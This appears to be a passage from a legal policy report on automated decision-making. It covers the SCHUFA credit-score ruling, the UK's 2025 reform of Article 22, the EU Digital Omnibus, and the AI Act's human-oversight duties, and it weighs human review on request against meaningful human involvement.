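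Much of what institutions now do with AI falls outside the rule. The rule protects individuals, including a café owner who trades in her own name, but not companies. It also does not cover tasks that involve no decision about a particular person, such as sorting answers to a consultation or choosing stories for a front page. If an AI system rejected a researcher's paper, the researcher could invoke the rule only by arguing that the rejection affected them as seriously as a refused loan.

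### A credit score that counted as a decision

The CJEU's case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

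If SCHUFA had not made a decision, nobody owed OQ an explanation, because the lender generally would not know how the score worked. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loans in almost all cases when the score was low. If the score had counted only as preparation, organisations could have avoided Article 22 by having one of them calculate the score and another sign the decision. An agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce such scores, but only if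 one of the article's exceptions applies.

Suppose Marta asks her bank for a €9,000 loan to replace a van. A credit agency scores her 38 out of 100, and the bank's guidance is to refuse anyone below 50. A clerk opens the application, sees the score and signs the refusal within a minute. The bank's clerks refuse 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 50.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency made an automated decision when it calculated Marta's score, because no person took part in the calculation and a score below 50 nearly always leads to a refusal. That remains true even though a clerk at the bank later signed the refusal. The agency therefore needs Marta's explicit consent, a law that authorises the scoring, or a convincing argument that her contract requires it.

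The answer could be different if the clerks examined each applicant's bank statements and lent to 40 of every 100 people with low scores. The score would then be one piece of evidence among several. A clerk might notice, for example, that Marta's score reflects a phone bill left unpaid by the previous tenant of her flat. The CJEU set no percentage, so a bank that refused 80 of 100 could not be sure how the ruling applied to it. A bank with careful clerks and a highly accurate scoring system might also refuse 98, and would need records showing that the clerks had reached their own view.

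The judgment is less useful if the bank calculates the score itself, because it concerned a decision split between two organisations. The outcome then depends on whether the clerk had a real part in the decision. European data protection authorities say that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It treated the decisions as automated because Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in them.

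A court can therefore rule that nominal human review does not satisfy the law, but only if somebody brings a case. Advisers at Polish job centres changed fewer than 1% of the profiles their computer assigned, which looks much like the bank that refused 98 of 100. To win on these grounds, a job seeker would have had to prove how little the advisers contributed, using records that only the job centre held.

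### Britain allows automation, with safeguards

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

If Marta lived in Leeds, her bank could now refuse her automatically without showing that automation was necessary or asking for her consent. It would have to tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights are close to those under the old exceptions, but the bank no longer has to qualify for an exception first.

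The old prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation can automate these decisions only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law requires or allows it and there is also a substantial public interest. This matters for disability benefits, because an agency can hardly assess a claim without health data. But earnings data is not sensitive in this sense, so the prohibition would not cover a British scheme like Robodebt.

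Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" and requires only that anyone judging the question consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting whether they will repay a loan. The clerk who signs Marta's refusal after glancing at the score is probably not meaningfully involved, so Marta would keep her safeguards.

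Ministers can fill this gap by issuing regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement. They could rule out any review in which the official never opens the file, or they could decide that one click is enough. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with a law firm for London's local authorities, recommends review that is timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

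Under this definition, as LOTI explains, human review is both a safeguard and the test of whether a decision is automated. This gives offices an incentive to consider their review meaningful, because they then do not have to offer the Act's four safeguards, though other duties may apply. If an office is wrong about its review, the people it decides about get neither a real review nor a notice that they can ask for one. Such mistakes are likely, since most employers in the ICO's study of recruitment believed that their tools only supported decisions.

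The Act has different rules for the police and intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In one respect this is better than what Marta gets, because nobody has to ask for the review. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as automated if an officer could have stopped it, even if the officer never looked at it.

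### What the European Commission wants to change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule allowing such decisions only in the same three situations. It would also let an organisation use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

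| | EU law in December 2026 | Commission's proposal | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed only in the same three situations | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Bank that automates loan refusals | Must show that this is necessary for the contract, or have consent or a law | Can rely on the contract even if a clerk could decide | Needs no exception |
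| Decision that uses health data | Explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Unchanged | Similar limits |
| Human intervention on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission is moving away from the general ban. The new wording changes less than this objection suggests, because "allowed only if" still forbids everything else. The new contract rule matters more. A bank that says it must automate its refusals currently has to explain why its clerks cannot do the work, and the proposal would remove that requirement. It would affect benefit agencies little, since they rely on laws rather than contracts.

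Member states have hesitated over the change. Early in 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, dropped it, as the digital rights network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus*. A new Council draft in May reworded the article but kept the phrase "right not to be subject" (Council of the EU, 2026). Its explanatory text, in *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), still said that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also take, and that it should use the least intrusive automated method when several work equally well. If courts followed that explanation, banks would get most of what the Commission had offered them.

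The European Parliament seems more protective of the safeguards on automated decisions. In June, a joint draft report from two of its committees largely preserved them, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that, so in December 2026 Article 22 still applies in its original form.

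### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The Digital Omnibus has already changed a different law, the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it lists as "high-risk". For public authorities, these include deciding who gets essential benefits and services, and reducing, stopping or reclaiming them. They also include assessing asylum and visa applications, judging the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation, and predicting whether someone will become a victim of crime.

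In courts, AI is high-risk if it helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration are also high-risk, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's service would probably be covered. Routine office work, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk. The high-risk list also includes creditworthiness checks and recruitment, but not café permits, public consultations, news selection or peer review.

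Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
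- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties address some of the failures in earlier systems. Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén score but not lower it, which is hard to reconcile with a power to override the output. Local managers in Poland who forbade overrides would have denied their advisers the authority these duties require. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act might not cover either system and almost certainly would not cover one like MiDAS.

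Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not require anyone to examine each case. It sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A benefits office could buy a system with clear explanations and an override button, train its staff well, and then give them one minute per file. A regulator could argue that the oversight was ineffective or the staff inadequately supported, but it would first need evidence, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught. The Act does not specifically require anyone to measure this.

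Some systems on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if they don't profile people, only do a narrow or preparatory task, and don't materially influence the decision. A summary influences a decision whenever it leaves out something important, so courts should be cautious about using this exemption for tools that summarise files.

### Sixteen more months for high-risk systems

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. It first proposed tying the start date to the availability of the standards, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), lawmakers split the AI amendments from the slower data proposals so that the amendments could pass before the August deadline.

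Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May that gives the high-risk rules a clear timeline, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendments have been in force since July. The rules for courts, benefits and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The deal also set a fixed date for the duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

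Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any court or benefits office in December 2026. The delay gives institutions time to design proper oversight, but it also lets them establish their working habits before the article applies. An agency that has cut its reviewers by late 2027 will find it harder to provide overseers who have the required competence than one that has kept its reviewers.

### The case for loosening the rule

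Banks and public bodies want to know in advance what they may automate, and Article 22 makes this difficult. A lender cannot easily prove that automation is "necessary" when a clerk could do the same work in 20 minutes. After the SCHUFA judgment, whether Article 22 applies may also depend on how strongly another organisation's staff rely on a score. The British government considered the old rules too complex, and Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* cites faster and more consistent decisions as the benefit of automation. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, says that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

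Loosening the rule might make institutions more honest about automation. If a bank needs a person in the process to stay outside Article 22, its cheapest option is a clerk who signs whatever the computer recommends. The applicant then waits longer, gets no better decision and may never learn that a machine made it. If the bank may automate openly, it can refuse the applicant in seconds, disclose that a computer made the decision and offer a person who will examine the whole file. Most applicants presumably want a quick answer, and those who want a human review can ask for one.

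This is a good argument when refusals do little harm and people can easily challenge them.

### The case for keeping it

Human review on request helps only the people who ask for it. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the British reform removes the right to meaningful human involvement from all significant decisions except those using sensitive data. It also thought the bill risked missing a chance to improve the safeguards for people whose cases a machine decides.

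People may not ask for human review because they never see the notice, don't understand it or don't expect to win. Reviewers in Michigan reversed most of the fraud penalties that a computer had imposed and nobody had appealed. Those who do ask may get help too late. Neither the GDPR nor the British Act requires a person to intervene before the decision takes effect, so an agency could stop a benefit and have somebody look at the case three weeks later.

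A general restriction that requires real human decisions also gives institutions a reason to keep staff, because it preserves, in Kulveit and colleagues' terms, some of their need for people. If the law requires a person only when someone asks, an institution can manage with far fewer staff. Those who remain will mostly see disputed cases, which makes it harder for them to learn what an ordinary case looks like.

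Article 22 protects people only if regulators and courts can recognise nominal review, which weakens the case for keeping it. If a signature is enough to comply, the rule does not ensure that a person exercises judgement. Requiring institutions to measure how well reviewers catch errors would help more than further debate about the word "solely" in the article.

### How many people ask for a human?

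The choice between these approaches depends heavily on how many wrongly refused people ask for a review. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish how often people request human intervention, so appeal rates elsewhere have to serve as a rough guide. At the US insurer Cigna, expected and actual appeal rates ranged from 5% to about 20%, depending on the kind of refusal, but American health insurance involves different sums and procedures.

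Suppose a bank's computer refuses 10,000 loan applications a month, 500 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants and 1% of the others ask for a human review, the bank has 145 cases to review. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 48 hours. If every justified request succeeds, the bank corrects 50 errors and leaves 450.

With the permit office's invented catch rates, clerks who spent a minute on every refusal would also correct 50 errors, but they would need 167 hours. On these numbers, review on request is better than nominal review. Clerks who spent 20 minutes on every refusal would correct 300 errors in 3,333 hours. Review on request would correct as many only if 60% of the wrongly refused applicants asked for it, and would then take about 132 hours.

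A regulator that allows automated decisions should therefore pay close attention to how easily people can ask for human review. A button beside the refusal that says "have a person check this" would probably attract more requests than a postal address in the terms. British ministers can already add to the required safeguards by regulation, including rules about how and when people can use them. They could require the button and make organisations publish how many people press it and how many of those decisions change.
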